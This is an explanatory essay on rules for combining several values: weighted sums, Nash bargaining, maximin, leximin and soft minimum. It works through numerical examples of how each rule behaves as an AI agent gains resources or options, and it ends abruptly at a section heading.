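# How rules for combining values behave as an AI gains resources and options

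## The rules and the ways an agent can grow

An aggregation rule selects one option from those available, based on how each scores under several standards. Economists developed such rules for groups that must reach a single decision and for parties who divide the gains from a bargain. An artificial agent needs one whenever its designers give it more than one standard of success, because the standards will rank some options differently and the agent can carry out only one. A rule's behaviour is fairly easy to describe when the options are fixed, but an AI system's options may expand as it acquires money, computing power and skills. A rule that produced sensible compromises when there were few options may produce lopsided ones when there are many.

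### Why an AI may have to combine values

The most familiar case involves several people. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that an AI whose decisions affect more than one person faces a problem of social choice, because it has to turn many conflicting preferences into one decision. Their test cases include allocating kidneys and charitable food. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, mostly hides the problem. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons, then train the language model to produce outputs with high reward. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe the result as a majoritarian compromise that can marginalise minority views.

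Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Half of a population scores three options 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them 0, ½ and 1. When the two groups' comparisons are pooled, every option ties with every other, so the data don't show that the middle option is a compromise. If the developers keep the two groups' scores separate, both the Nash product and the maximin rule (formulas below) select the middle option. A plain sum still ties all three options at 1.

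One person can have several goals too. A dam operator wants hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, but storing more water for farms raises the flood risk. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to the common practice of combining such goals into one reward by trial and error, partly because the engineer who sets the penalties then makes a trade-off that somebody else, such as a government, should make.

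An agent might also have a single correct goal but not know which one it is. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), considers an agent whose designers know only that the right utility function is in a given set. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) use the same formulas for both cases, so each score may stand for either a moral system with some chance of being correct or one person's preferences.

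The two readings lead to different results once the agent can learn. In the post's toy example, one option scores 5 by the first candidate function and 0 by the second, another scores 0 and 5, and a compromise scores 3 by both. The agent then makes an observation that indicates the correct function three times in four. If it follows the observation, its expected score by the correct function is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, which is higher than the compromise's 3. An observation can't help in this way when two people must both live with the outcome, because neither person's preferences will turn out to be false.

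### Options, frontier and disagreement point

A value function scores each outcome by how well it serves one value, one person or one hypothesis about what is good. Depending on the field, writers call it a utility function, an objective or a reward. The feasible set contains every combination of scores the agent can bring about.

Suppose an agent serves two values, A and B, and has four plans. Plans 1 to 4 score (12, 1), (8, 4), (5, 6) and (5, 5), with A's score first. These four pairs are the feasible set. Plan 3 matches plan 4 on A and beats it on B, so the agent has no reason to choose plan 4. The Pareto frontier consists of the combinations in which no value can score higher without another scoring lower. Here it contains plans 1, 2 and 3, but it doesn't rank them. Hayes and colleagues note that scores on several objectives give only a partial ordering, which further information has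 to complete. The aggregation rule supplies that information.

An agent can also choose between plans by lottery. If it carries out plan 2 with probability 0.2 and plan 3 with probability 0.8, it expects 5.6 on both values, which is a higher minimum than any single plan offers. Allowing lotteries makes the feasible set convex, as standard bargaining theory assumes, meaning that the set contains every point on the line between any two of its points. The four-plan example leaves lotteries out to keep the arithmetic short. Lotteries are also unwelcome in some real cases. For example, Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicine.

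The disagreement point is the set of scores from which Nash bargaining measures each value's gain. Between two people, it is what each gets when bargaining fails, as defined in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Inside one AI, no party can leave the bargaining, so a designer has to choose a substitute. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* uses the outcome that the designers expect if the agent shuts down immediately. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against a random choice between the two options on offer. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that designers usually leave the disagreement point implicit. For the four plans, let the disagreement point be (0, 0), the scores if the agent does nothing.

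### The rules and what they select

Write v₁, …, vₙ for an option's scores by n value functions.

The **weighted sum** multiplies each score by a fixed weight and maximises the total:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

With equal weights, the four plans total 13, 12, 11 and 10, so the rule selects plan 1. If B counts 1.4 times as much as A, plan 2 wins with 13.6, against 13.4 for plans 1 and 3. If B counts twice as much as A, plan 3 wins with 17.

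**Nash bargaining** goes back to Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, which treats a bargain between two individuals. With dᵢ for the disagreement score of value i, the rule considers only options that leave no value below its disagreement score and maximises the product of the gains:

(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂) × … × (vₙ − dₙ)

From (0, 0) the products are 12, 32, 30 and 25, and the rule selects plan 2. If the disagreement point moves to (0, 3), plan 1 drops out, the remaining products become 8, 15 and 10, and the rule selects plan 3. The choice of zero can therefore change which plan wins. It is also hard to learn from data. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep the products positive. The constant cancels out of every pairwise comparison, so comparison data cannot reveal it, yet different constants may lead to different winners.

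**Maximin** maximises the lowest score, min(v₁, …, vₙ). The lowest scores here are 1, 4, 5 and 5, so plans 3 and 4 tie, even though plan 4 is off the frontier. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) explains that this happens because an improvement for anyone other than the worst-off party may leave the minimum unchanged.

**Leximin** fixes this by sorting each option's scores from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. Plans 3 and 4 both have a lowest score of 5, but plan 3's second-lowest score is 6 and plan 4's is 5, so leximin selects plan 3. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) applies the same procedure to gains over the disagreement point, which makes no difference when that point is (0, 0). Smith and colleagues use "leximin" for a different procedure, in which an agent optimises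 a first objective, then a second, in a fixed order of priority. With A first, that procedure selects plan 1, which true leximin ranks last.

The generalised Gini welfare function connects leximin to the sum. It multiplies the lowest score by the largest weight, the second-lowest by the next largest, and so on, then adds the results. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that equal weights give the ordinary sum and that the function approaches leximin as the ratio between successive weights goes to infinity. On the four plans, a ratio of 1 selects plan 1, a ratio of 1.5 selects plan 2, and a ratio of 3 already selects plan 3.

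The **soft minimum** is a smooth function that lies between the average and the lowest score:

−(1/k) × ln[(e^(−kv₁) + e^(−kv₂) + … + e^(−kvₙ)) / n]

When the positive parameter k is near zero, the rule gives almost the average. As k grows, the lowest score comes to dominate, because e^(−kv) is largest where v is smallest. The table shows all the results, with the winners in bold.

| Plan | Scores (A, B) | Equal-weight sum | Nash product | Lowest score | Soft minimum, k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
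|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 1) | **13** | 12 | 1 | **6.35** | 5.06 | 1.69 |
| 2 | (8, 4) | 12 | **32** | 4 | 5.98 | **5.80** | 4.67 |
| 3 | (5, 6) | 11 | 30 | **5** | 5.50 | 5.49 | **5.38** |
| 4 | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | **5** | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Other functions can also soften a minimum. One that Smith and colleagues test averages 1 − e^(−cx) over the scores x. It ranks options exactly as the formula above does with k = c, since one is an increasing function of the other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, propose an average in which each score v has a weight proportional to e^(−αv). This also ranges from the average to the minimum, but raising a score can lower the result. With α = 1, raising B from 1 to 3 while A stays at 0 lowers it from 0.27 to 0.14. The logarithmic form never falls when a score rises, which is a good reason to prefer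 it.

Caution here means the extra weight a rule gives to low scores. The equal-weight sum has none and maximin has the most. Zhong and colleagues place the average, the Nash product and the minimum in one family of power means, with exponents of 1, 0 and minus infinity respectively. The soft minimum also ranges from the average to the minimum, but it uses a different formula, and the difference matters once scores grow. Multiplying all scores by ten never changes a power mean's ranking, but adding ten to all of them can. The reverse is true of the soft minimum.

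### Four kinds of growth

A comment under *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* describes a general "Ensemble Stability problem", which is how designers can keep an AI with several utility functions, some of them possibly wrong, from sacrificing the rest to a wrong one. The commenter suggests a rule that starts close to linear and approaches maximin as the AI's resources go to infinity. Whether that is wise depends on what "resources" covers, and discussions of capable AI tend to treat several different things as one.

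*More resources of the same kind.* The agent gets a bigger budget and spends it on the activities it already had. In the simplest case, every score rises in proportion. If all the scores triple, the sum, the Nash product and maximin select the same plans as before. The soft minimum with k = 0.1 switches from plan 2, which it now scores at 16.30, to plan 3, at 16.39, because tripling the scores affects its ranking exactly as tripling k would. Proportional growth is a special case, since many goods have diminishing returns.

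The agent may discover or invent *new options*. Suppose it finds a fifth plan with scores (20, 0.5). The equal-weight sum selects this plan, and B falls from 1 to 0.5. The soft minimum with k = 0.1 also selects it, because it scores 6.10 and the previous choice scores 5.80. B then falls from 4 to 0.5, a much larger loss than under the sum. Nash bargaining and maximin still select the same plans as before.

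In *uneven growth*, one value becomes much easier to serve than the others. Suppose a new technology makes every plan ten times as good for A. A weighted sum in which B counts double then switches from plan 3 to plan 1. Every plan's Nash product rises tenfold, so plan 2 still ranks first. Smith and colleagues tested a version of this in small grid worlds, where an agent earned one reward for doing its task and another for avoiding side effects such as dropped bottles. They multiplied one reward at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100. They note that, in their set-up, changing the environment is mathematically equivalent to changing the agent's scaling factors. A rule that depends on units will therefore respond in the same way whether a real breakthrough occurs or somebody decides to score A out of 1,000 instead of 100. Normalisation, the choice of units and zero points that makes different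 value functions comparable, has to deal with both.

An agent can grow by searching more of the options it already has, but the scores of those options may contain errors. Suppose each option has a 1 percent chance of a mistake that overstates A's score by a huge amount. An agent that looks at 10 options encounters at least one such mistake with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. An agent that looks at 1,000 options is almost certain to encounter one, and if it maximises a sum it will select one, so the stronger search makes its choices worse.

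A real system will often grow in several of these ways at once. Separating them is still useful because a rule can handle one and fail badly at another. For example, the tenfold change in A doesn't affect the result of Nash bargaining, but moving the disagreement point does.

### Two budgets

Four plans are too few to show the effects of long-term growth. Two budget problems let resources grow without limit. In each, the agent splits R units of resources, giving x to value A and y to value B, with x + y = R and neither amount negative. The disagreement point is (0, 0), the scores from spending nothing.

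In the **linear budget**, A scores 2x and B scores y. Each unit adds two points for A or one point for B, however many units the agent has already used. The Pareto frontier is a straight line from (2R, 0) to (0, R), and a larger R moves the line outwards without changing its slope.

In the **satiable budget**, A scores x and B scores 10 ln(1 + y). The first unit given to B adds 6.9 points. The first 99 units together add 46, and it takes another 900 to bring the total to 69. B's score rises at a rate of 10/(1 + y), so each further unit adds less, although the score never reaches a ceiling. Each unit given to A always adds one point. B is roughly like a person's need for food, and A is like an open-ended project such as collecting knowledge. The frontier bends increasingly as R grows.

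### What "stable" can mean

A rule might count as stable if the shares of the budget, x/R and y/R, approach fixed numbers as R grows. This is a weak requirement because the shares can approach 1 and 0, so a rule that gives nearly all resources to one value may still count as stable. It therefore also matters where the shares settle, and whether the neglected value still gains in absolute terms while its share shrinks.

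A second meaning is that **no value loses when options are added**. The equal-weight sum fails this test with the fifth plan above, which leaves B with half of what it had. People deciding whether to support a more capable agent would care a great deal about this property.

**No reversal from an irrelevant option** is a separate requirement that also concerns added options. If a new option appears and the rule does not select it, the choice among the old options should stay the same. Any rule that maximises a fixed function of the scores meets this requirement, but a rule that normalises scores against the available options can fail it. Suppose a designer divides each value's scores by the best score available for that value and then adds them up. On the original four plans the divisors are 12 and 6, and plan 3 wins with 5/12 + 6/6 = 1.42. If a plan that scores (0, 12) is added, B's divisor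 doubles, the new plan totals only 1.00, and plan 1 wins with 1.08. Adding a plan that the rule does not select has moved the agent from a balanced plan to the most lopsided of the original four.

The remaining meaning is **bounded harm from a wrong score**: one mistake in one value function should do only limited harm to the other values. No rule in the table handles every kind of mistake. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that a single person with welfare 0 forces both the Nash product and the minimum to 0, whatever everybody else's welfare is. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a change in one person's score can move a sum by at most 1. The rules rank differently when an error can overstate a score without limit. If an error records A's score for plan 1 as 1,000, Nash bargaining switches to plan 1 and B drops from 4 to 1, but maximin still rejects plan 1 because its lowest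 score is still 1. Maximin is vulnerable to a value function with the wrong zero point. The comment on ensemble stability describes a function whose scores are all well below the others', so that it takes the agent's attention and resources away from the other values. If 20 is subtracted from each of B's scores, B has the lowest score in every plan, so maximin ranks the smallest gain for B above any gain for A. The same subtraction doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the plans.

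## Weighted sums

Developers use the weighted sum more than any other aggregation rule because it turns several scores into one number that standard training methods can maximise. But it easily produces extreme choices that give nearly all resources to one value. This depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier as well as on the weights, so equal weights may still produce a lopsided result.

### Where the line touches

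On a graph with A's score on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, all combinations with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The ratio of the weights sets the line's slope, and higher totals lie on parallel lines further out. The rule chooses the last feasible point the line touches as it slides outwards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same picture for any number of objectives, with a hyperplane in place of the line.

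If the frontier bulges outwards, the line touches it at one point, and tilting the line slightly usually moves that point slightly. If the frontier is straight, the line touches it only at one end, unless the two have the same slope, in which case every point on the frontier ties.

The linear budget has a straight frontier. A scores 2x and B scores y, with x + y = R, so the equal-weight total is 2x + (R − x) = R + x. Each unit moved from B to A raises the total by 1. Maximizing the total therefore puts all of R into A, whether R is 10 or 10 million, and B's score stays at 0.

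If B's score counts w times as much as A's, the total becomes wR + (2 − w)x, so A gets everything when w is 1.99 and B gets everything when w is 2.01. The switch happens at w = 2 for every R, but its effect on the scores grows with R. Few designers could claim to know the right weights to within 1 percent, yet at R = 1,000,000 a change of about that size takes A from 2 million points to 0 and B from 0 to 1 million.

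### Compromises that no weights reach

When the Pareto frontier curves inwards, a weighted sum can miss a compromise whatever the weights. In the earlier example, plans 1, 2 and 3 scored (12, 1), (8, 4) and (5, 6), and the rule selected plan 2 when B counted 1.4 times as much as A. Suppose plan 2 scores (8, 3.8) instead. It is still on the Pareto frontier, since plan 1 is worse for B and plan 3 is worse for A. If B counts w times as much as A, plan 2 beats plan 1 only when 8 + 3.8w > 12 + w, which requires w to be above 1.43. It beats plan 3 only when w is below 1.36, so no choice of weights selects plan 2.

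A weighted sum cannot select (8, 3.8) because it lies just inside the straight line joining plans 1 and 3. With any positive weights, at least one of those plans has a higher total. A product can still select it, because 8 × 3.8 = 30.4, just above plan 3's 30. Lines of equal product are curved, so they can fit into a shallow hollow. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) maximises a product for this reason, but notes that this still misses some solutions.

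Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested the effect in a small game where a submarine looks for treasure and more valuable treasures lie further away. The two objectives are treasure and speed, and the frontier has ten points on an inward curve. They trained an agent with each of 11 weightings, from all weight on treasure to all weight on speed. The 11 runs found only two of the ten points, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as the geometry predicts. A rule that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point can in theory reach every point, but it found only three, so imperfect learning also limits what an agent finds. An algorithm that keeps track of many trade-offs at once found nine.

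It is less clear how often such hollows occur in practice. Lotteries over plans fill them in. An agent that carries out plan 1 with probability 3/7 and plan 3 with probability 4/7 expects 8 for A and 3.86 for B, slightly better than the plan that no weights select. But the mixtures lie on a straight line between the two plans, so a mixture never has a higher weighted sum than both of them.

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are inadequate for language models because training creates a non-convex relation between a model's parameters and its scores. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that such non-convexity does not by itself put a compromise out of reach. They study agents whose objectives include a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as is common in language-model training. Under their conditions, which include adequate exploration, the problem is non-convex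 in the policy but convex in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so every point on the frontier can be reached with some set of weights. Their proof covers only idealised agents with finitely many states and actions.

The experimental gains from changing the weights during training are also modest. In one of Lu and colleagues' comparisons on mathematics problems, their method raised accuracy from 78.9 to 80.5 percent and slightly improved brevity and clarity, but accuracy fell by a point when the weights were balanced. In one test in *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimises the software around a language-model agent, a single design ended up best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off left and the shape of the frontier did not matter.

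The penalty in Jiang and colleagues' setting also makes a flat frontier curved. Suppose an agent has two actions, one scoring 1 on A and 0 on B, the other scoring 0 on A and 1 on B, and a reference policy that picks each half the time. If A has weight w, B has weight 1 − w, and the penalty has strength β, their formula gives the first action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/β)). With β = 1, a weight of 0.6 on A gives a probability of 55 percent. With β = 0.05, the value in their language-model experiment, the same weight gives 98 percent, so a weak penalty leaves most of the flip in place. Jiang and colleagues compare the weight to a dial that moves the result along the frontier at an uneven speed. When they trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts with evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about six times the smallest.

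### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns can round the frontier without any penalty. Replace the scores in the linear budget with 2√x for A and √y for B. The equal-weight total is highest where one more unit adds as much to A as to B:

1/√x = 1/(2√y), so x = 4y

A gets 80 percent of the budget and B gets 20 percent at every R. The frontier is a quarter of an ellipse, and a small change in weight has a small effect on the split. As w goes from 1.99 to 2.01, A's share falls from 50.3 to 49.8 percent. With linear scores, the same change moved the whole budget.

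The shares stay constant here because the returns on both values diminish in the same way. In the satiable budget, the shares change because only B's returns diminish. A scores x and B scores 10 ln(1 + y), so another unit always adds 1 point to A but adds 10/(1 + y) to B. B has the better return until y = 9, where the returns are equal. The rule therefore gives everything to B up to R = 9 and every further unit to A.

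| R | Units to A | Units to B | B's share | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 17.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% | 23.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 23.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 9 | 9% | 23.0 |
| 1,000 | 991 | 9 | 0.9% | 23.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,991 | 9 | about 0.001% | 23.0 |

The choice shifts from one extreme to the other as the agent gains resources. B never loses anything in absolute terms, but it gains nothing from the last 999,991 units, although spending the whole budget on B would have raised its score to 138. This may be acceptable if the two functions measure what matters, because each of those units did more good elsewhere, but it will look like a bad deal if B is a person who agreed to the arrangement when R was 9.

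A higher weight on B only delays the change, and no fixed weight keeps B's share steady as R grows. With weight w, B's allocation stops growing at 10w − 1 units. To give B half of a million-unit budget, w would have to be about 50,000, and B would then receive the entire budget until R passed 500,000.

### Armstrong's robot

Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that an extreme choice can be the correct response to uncertainty, even though it looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. In his example, a robot on a short row of squares can move one square or stay put each turn. One candidate reward function gives a point for each turn on the left square, the other gives a point for each turn on the right square, and the middle square earns nothing. The robot gives the left function a 50.1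 percent chance of being correct and the right function 49.9 percent, and can't learn more. It maximises expected reward by going left and staying there forever.

Armstrong defends this policy by asking what somebody who cares only about the right square would have agreed to before knowing which function would be more probable. If each function is equally likely to be the more probable one, a robot that follows only that function has a 50 percent chance of spending all its time on the right, so this person expects it to spend half its turns there. A robot that walks back and forth spends half its turns in the middle and only a quarter on the right. Both sides would therefore accept the one-sided policy in advance, and one of them would object only after learning which function was more probable.

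The argument is sound, but the difference in expected reward can be very small. If the robot spends the first 500 of 1,000 turns on the left and then crosses over, its expected reward is just under 500, against 501 for staying left. When the frontier is this flat, an even split gives up almost no expected reward, so even a weak reason for preferring balance would justify it. The argument also depends on each side having had an equal chance of being the favourite, so it doesn't apply to a person whose preferences had the lower weight from the start.

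Armstrong mentions a related failure. An ideal reward function is probably complicated, so if the learning process favours simple functions, it will tend to give the ideal one a low probability. The ideal function might also be missing from the candidates, or be harder to satisfy than the others, in which case a weighted sum diverts effort to the easier ones. Armstrong proposes normalising the functions to correct for differences in difficulty.

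In a variant with diminishing returns, after n turns on a square the next turn there is worth 1/(log(n) + 1) instead of 1, and the robot discounts future rewards. Armstrong states that the best policy then returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero. If the left function has a 90 percent chance of being correct, its next turn stays more valuable than a first turn on the right until 0.9/(ln(n) + 1) falls below 0.1, which takes about 3,000 turns. At 99 percent, it takes about 10⁴² turns. Returns that diminish this slowly therefore keep the less likely value from being neglected only when the probabilities are fairly close.

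Armstrong then adds two squares. One gives 0.7 by the left function and 0.5 by the right, and the other gives the reverse. With the original probabilities, the first square has an expected reward of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.600, better than the 0.501 from the far left, so the robot stays on that square. The left function's probability would have to exceed 62.5 percent before the robot chose the far left again. The new squares have rounded the frontier, so a small error in the probabilities now does little harm. A trade can also harm one of the values. If a square gives 1.5 by the left function and −0.1 by the right, its expected reward is 0.70, and the robot prefers it to the far left even though the right function's value falls below zero.

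Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't unduly fear such results if the agent:

- maximises the probability-weighted mix and not just the most likely function;
- has an ideal function among its candidates, without an unfair penalty on its probability;
- normalises the functions;
- takes explicit account of any diminishing returns in what people want.

Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. The fourth is also demanding, since B's share still falls towards zero even though the satiable budget meets that condition.

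### Harsanyi's theorem

If weighted sums behave like this, why use them? The main argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a few plausible principles leave no alternative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an accessible version. It concerns prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it assumes that each person's ranking of prospects and the overall ranking all satisfy four axioms:

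- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then adding the same chance of Z to both doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between them is worse.

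These axioms imply that each ranking orders prospects by the expected value of some numerical score, usually called utility. The theorem adds a Pareto principle: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The overall score is therefore a weighted sum of the individual scores, with positive weights.

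The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob. Let each have a worst outcome that scores 0 and a best outcome that scores 1, and let W(a, b) be the overall score when Ann gets a and Bob gets b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of a and Bob an even chance of b, so neither person prefers one toss to the other. By the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good overall, so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Ann is also indifferent between getting a for certain and getting 1 with probability a. If Bob gets 0 either way, the same principle gives W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, so W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1), which is a weighted sum of a and b. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob.

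The other rules break this pattern. Suppose one option scores (10, 0) and another (0, 10). Maximin gives both a value of 0, but a coin toss between them has expected scores of (5, 5) and so a value of 5. For the two options and the toss, Nash bargaining from (0, 0) gives 0, 0 and 25, and the soft minimum with k = 1 gives 0.69, 0.69 and 5. All three rules rank the toss above either option, which conflicts with the independence axiom that a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, a forum post in favour of a rule based on products, accepts this consequence and rejects the axiom.

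A designer can avoid the conflict by applying the minimum to each final outcome and then taking the average. The toss is then worth 0, since one person always gets nothing. But the rule ranks a certain (1, 1) above the toss, even though both people expect 5 from the toss and would get only 1 otherwise. The rule satisfies independence but violates the Pareto principle.

People disagree about which principle to give up. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial and attributes the linear form of expected utility to independence. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* explains the standard objection to independence, which is that it conflicts with some preferences that seem rational, such as a willingness to pay a premium for certainty. Fairness is another reason for doubt. If two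 patients need the only dose of a drug, many people would think it better to toss a coin than to just give it to one of them, but an equal-weight sum ranks the two procedures equally.

Relaxing the Pareto principle slightly doesn't take a rule far from a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that a rule that violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance stays within half that tolerance of some weighted sum.

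Several writers apply the theorem beyond groups of people. *A fungibility theorem* uses a related result to argue that a single agent with several values should maximise the expectation of a linear combination of them. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) similarly argue that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should, by default, weight each theory's verdict by its probability. The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses an AI that would act on humanity's considered wishes, and argues that designers who want to add a term for equality should distrust that intuition and keep the axioms.

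That advice goes further than the theorem does. The theorem adds up utilities, and a person's utility need not rise in proportion to their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this objection, due to Amartya Sen, with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while 10 units for one and none for the other gives 3.16. The sum favours the equal outcome without a separate term for equality. But this requires everyone to be equally averse to risk, because the same curve determines how people value gambles with their own well-being. So the theorem supports adding the scores, but it doesn't determine how large the weights should be or require the straight-line scores that produced the extreme choice in the linear budget.

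### Long shots

Expected totals create a different problem when scores have no upper limit. Suppose an agent has a safe plan that scores 100 on both A and B. It then finds a plan that has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring a billion on A and otherwise scores zero on both values. The expected total rises from 200 to 1,000, so an agent that maximizes an equal-weight sum takes the gamble, even though it will almost certainly score zero on both. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them is a gamble like this.

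Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how reasonable each step towards such a gamble can look. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 1,000 exchanges, the chance of getting any extra years is 37 percent. After 50,000, it is below one in 10²¹. An agent that maximises expected years always takes the last ticket available, so each further ticket it is offered makes it less likely to get any extra years.

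Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it would give up any certain good for any chance, however small, of a large enough one. Others call this fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) extends the idea to sacrifices that slightly reduce the chance of an extreme disaster. An expected value theory is reckless exactly when it sets no upper bound on the value of payoffs.

One such value function is enough to make a weighted sum reckless. If A's score can't exceed 100 but B's has no limit, the total has no limit either, as long as B has some positive weight. If B's weight is cut to a thousandth, a long shot has the same effect once its value to B is a thousand times as large. Beckstead and Thomas use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that, under moral uncertainty, anyone who accepts the theorem's premises and gives any credence to a reckless theory must have reckless preferences.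 One escape is to follow only the theory with the highest credence, but that abandons the Pareto principle, and it still sends the robot left in Armstrong's example.

Recklessness also weakens the argument from independence. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble with infinitely many possible results, each finite, that a reckless theory ranks above every one of those results. The three alternatives to the weighted sum looked odd because they rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes. Expected utility without an upper bound has a similar oddity, but only in gambles with infinitely many possible results.

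### Putting a ceiling on the scores

One reply is to cap the scores. Suppose x years of life have a utility of x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. In the fifth exchange, the devil offers 100,000 years with probability 0.995, which has an expected utility of 0.99402. In the sixth, he offers a million years with probability 0.994, which lowers the expected utility to 0.99392. The person keeps the fifth ticket because no later one has a higher expected utility.

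This person has turned down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1 percent drop in probability, and would still refuse a trillion times as many. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and prove that any theory that is neither reckless nor timid must violate transitivity. They find recklessness, timidity and violating transitivity all hard to accept.

A ceiling creates other problems. If 10¹⁰ happy years bring a life close to the maximum, then 10⁸⁰ years are barely better. Suppose a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years would not make up for one extra second of misery on tails. If the ceiling applies to the whole world, the importance of helping people depends on what happens in places the agent can't affect. Relieving extreme poverty would hardly matter if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies.

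The split that a weighted sum produces also depends on which value functions have a ceiling. Suppose A in the satiable budget instead scores 1,000x/(x + 1,000), which starts out almost equal to x but never exceeds 1,000. B still scores 10 ln(1 + y), which grows slowly but without limit. At R = 1,000,000, B now gets 73 percent of the budget, up from 0.001 percent, and at R = 1,000,000,000 it gets 99 percent. The ceiling on A doesn't produce a balanced split at large R, because the surplus goes to B.

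Ceilings don't stop a theory from prioritizing improbable cases either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already close to the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, the world is well below the ceiling, and helping a few people adds much more. A bounded theory may therefore favor helping a few people in the unlikely case over helping everyone in the likely one. An agent with enough resources to bring every score near its maximum would have the same incentive to focus on improbable situations in which it had failed.

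## Nash bargaining

In the linear budget, a weighted sum moved every unit from A to B when B's weight rose from 1.99 to 2.01. Nash bargaining chooses the split that maximizes the product of the values' gains over the disagreement point. It therefore splits the same budget evenly, and a small change in the weights changes the split only slightly. If any value gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule gives every value some gain whenever that is possible.

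The weighted version raises each gain to a power:

(v₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (v₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (vₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and equal weights give the same ranking as the plain product. A logarithm rises whenever its input rises, so the option with the highest product also has the highest value of

w₁ ln(v₁ − d₁) + w₂ ln(v₂ − d₂) + … + wₙ ln(vₙ − dₙ)

Nash bargaining is therefore also a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of the gains. Raising a gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 1 million to 2 million, so the rule has diminishing returns even when the scores have none.

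In the linear budget, A scores 2x and B scores R − x. If A has weight w, the rule maximises w ln(2x) + (1 − w) ln(R − x). At the best split, moving a little money either way makes no difference:

w/x = (1 − w)/(R − x), so x = wR

Each value gets a share of the budget equal to its weight, whatever R is. With equal weights, A scores R and B scores R/2. An error of one percentage point in the weights shifts 1 percent of the budget. Armstrong's robot, which gave one reward function a 50.1 percent chance of being correct, would spend about half its turns at each end of the row. Maximizing the weighted sum rules out this compromise, even though it would lower the sum only slightly.

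### Why units drop out

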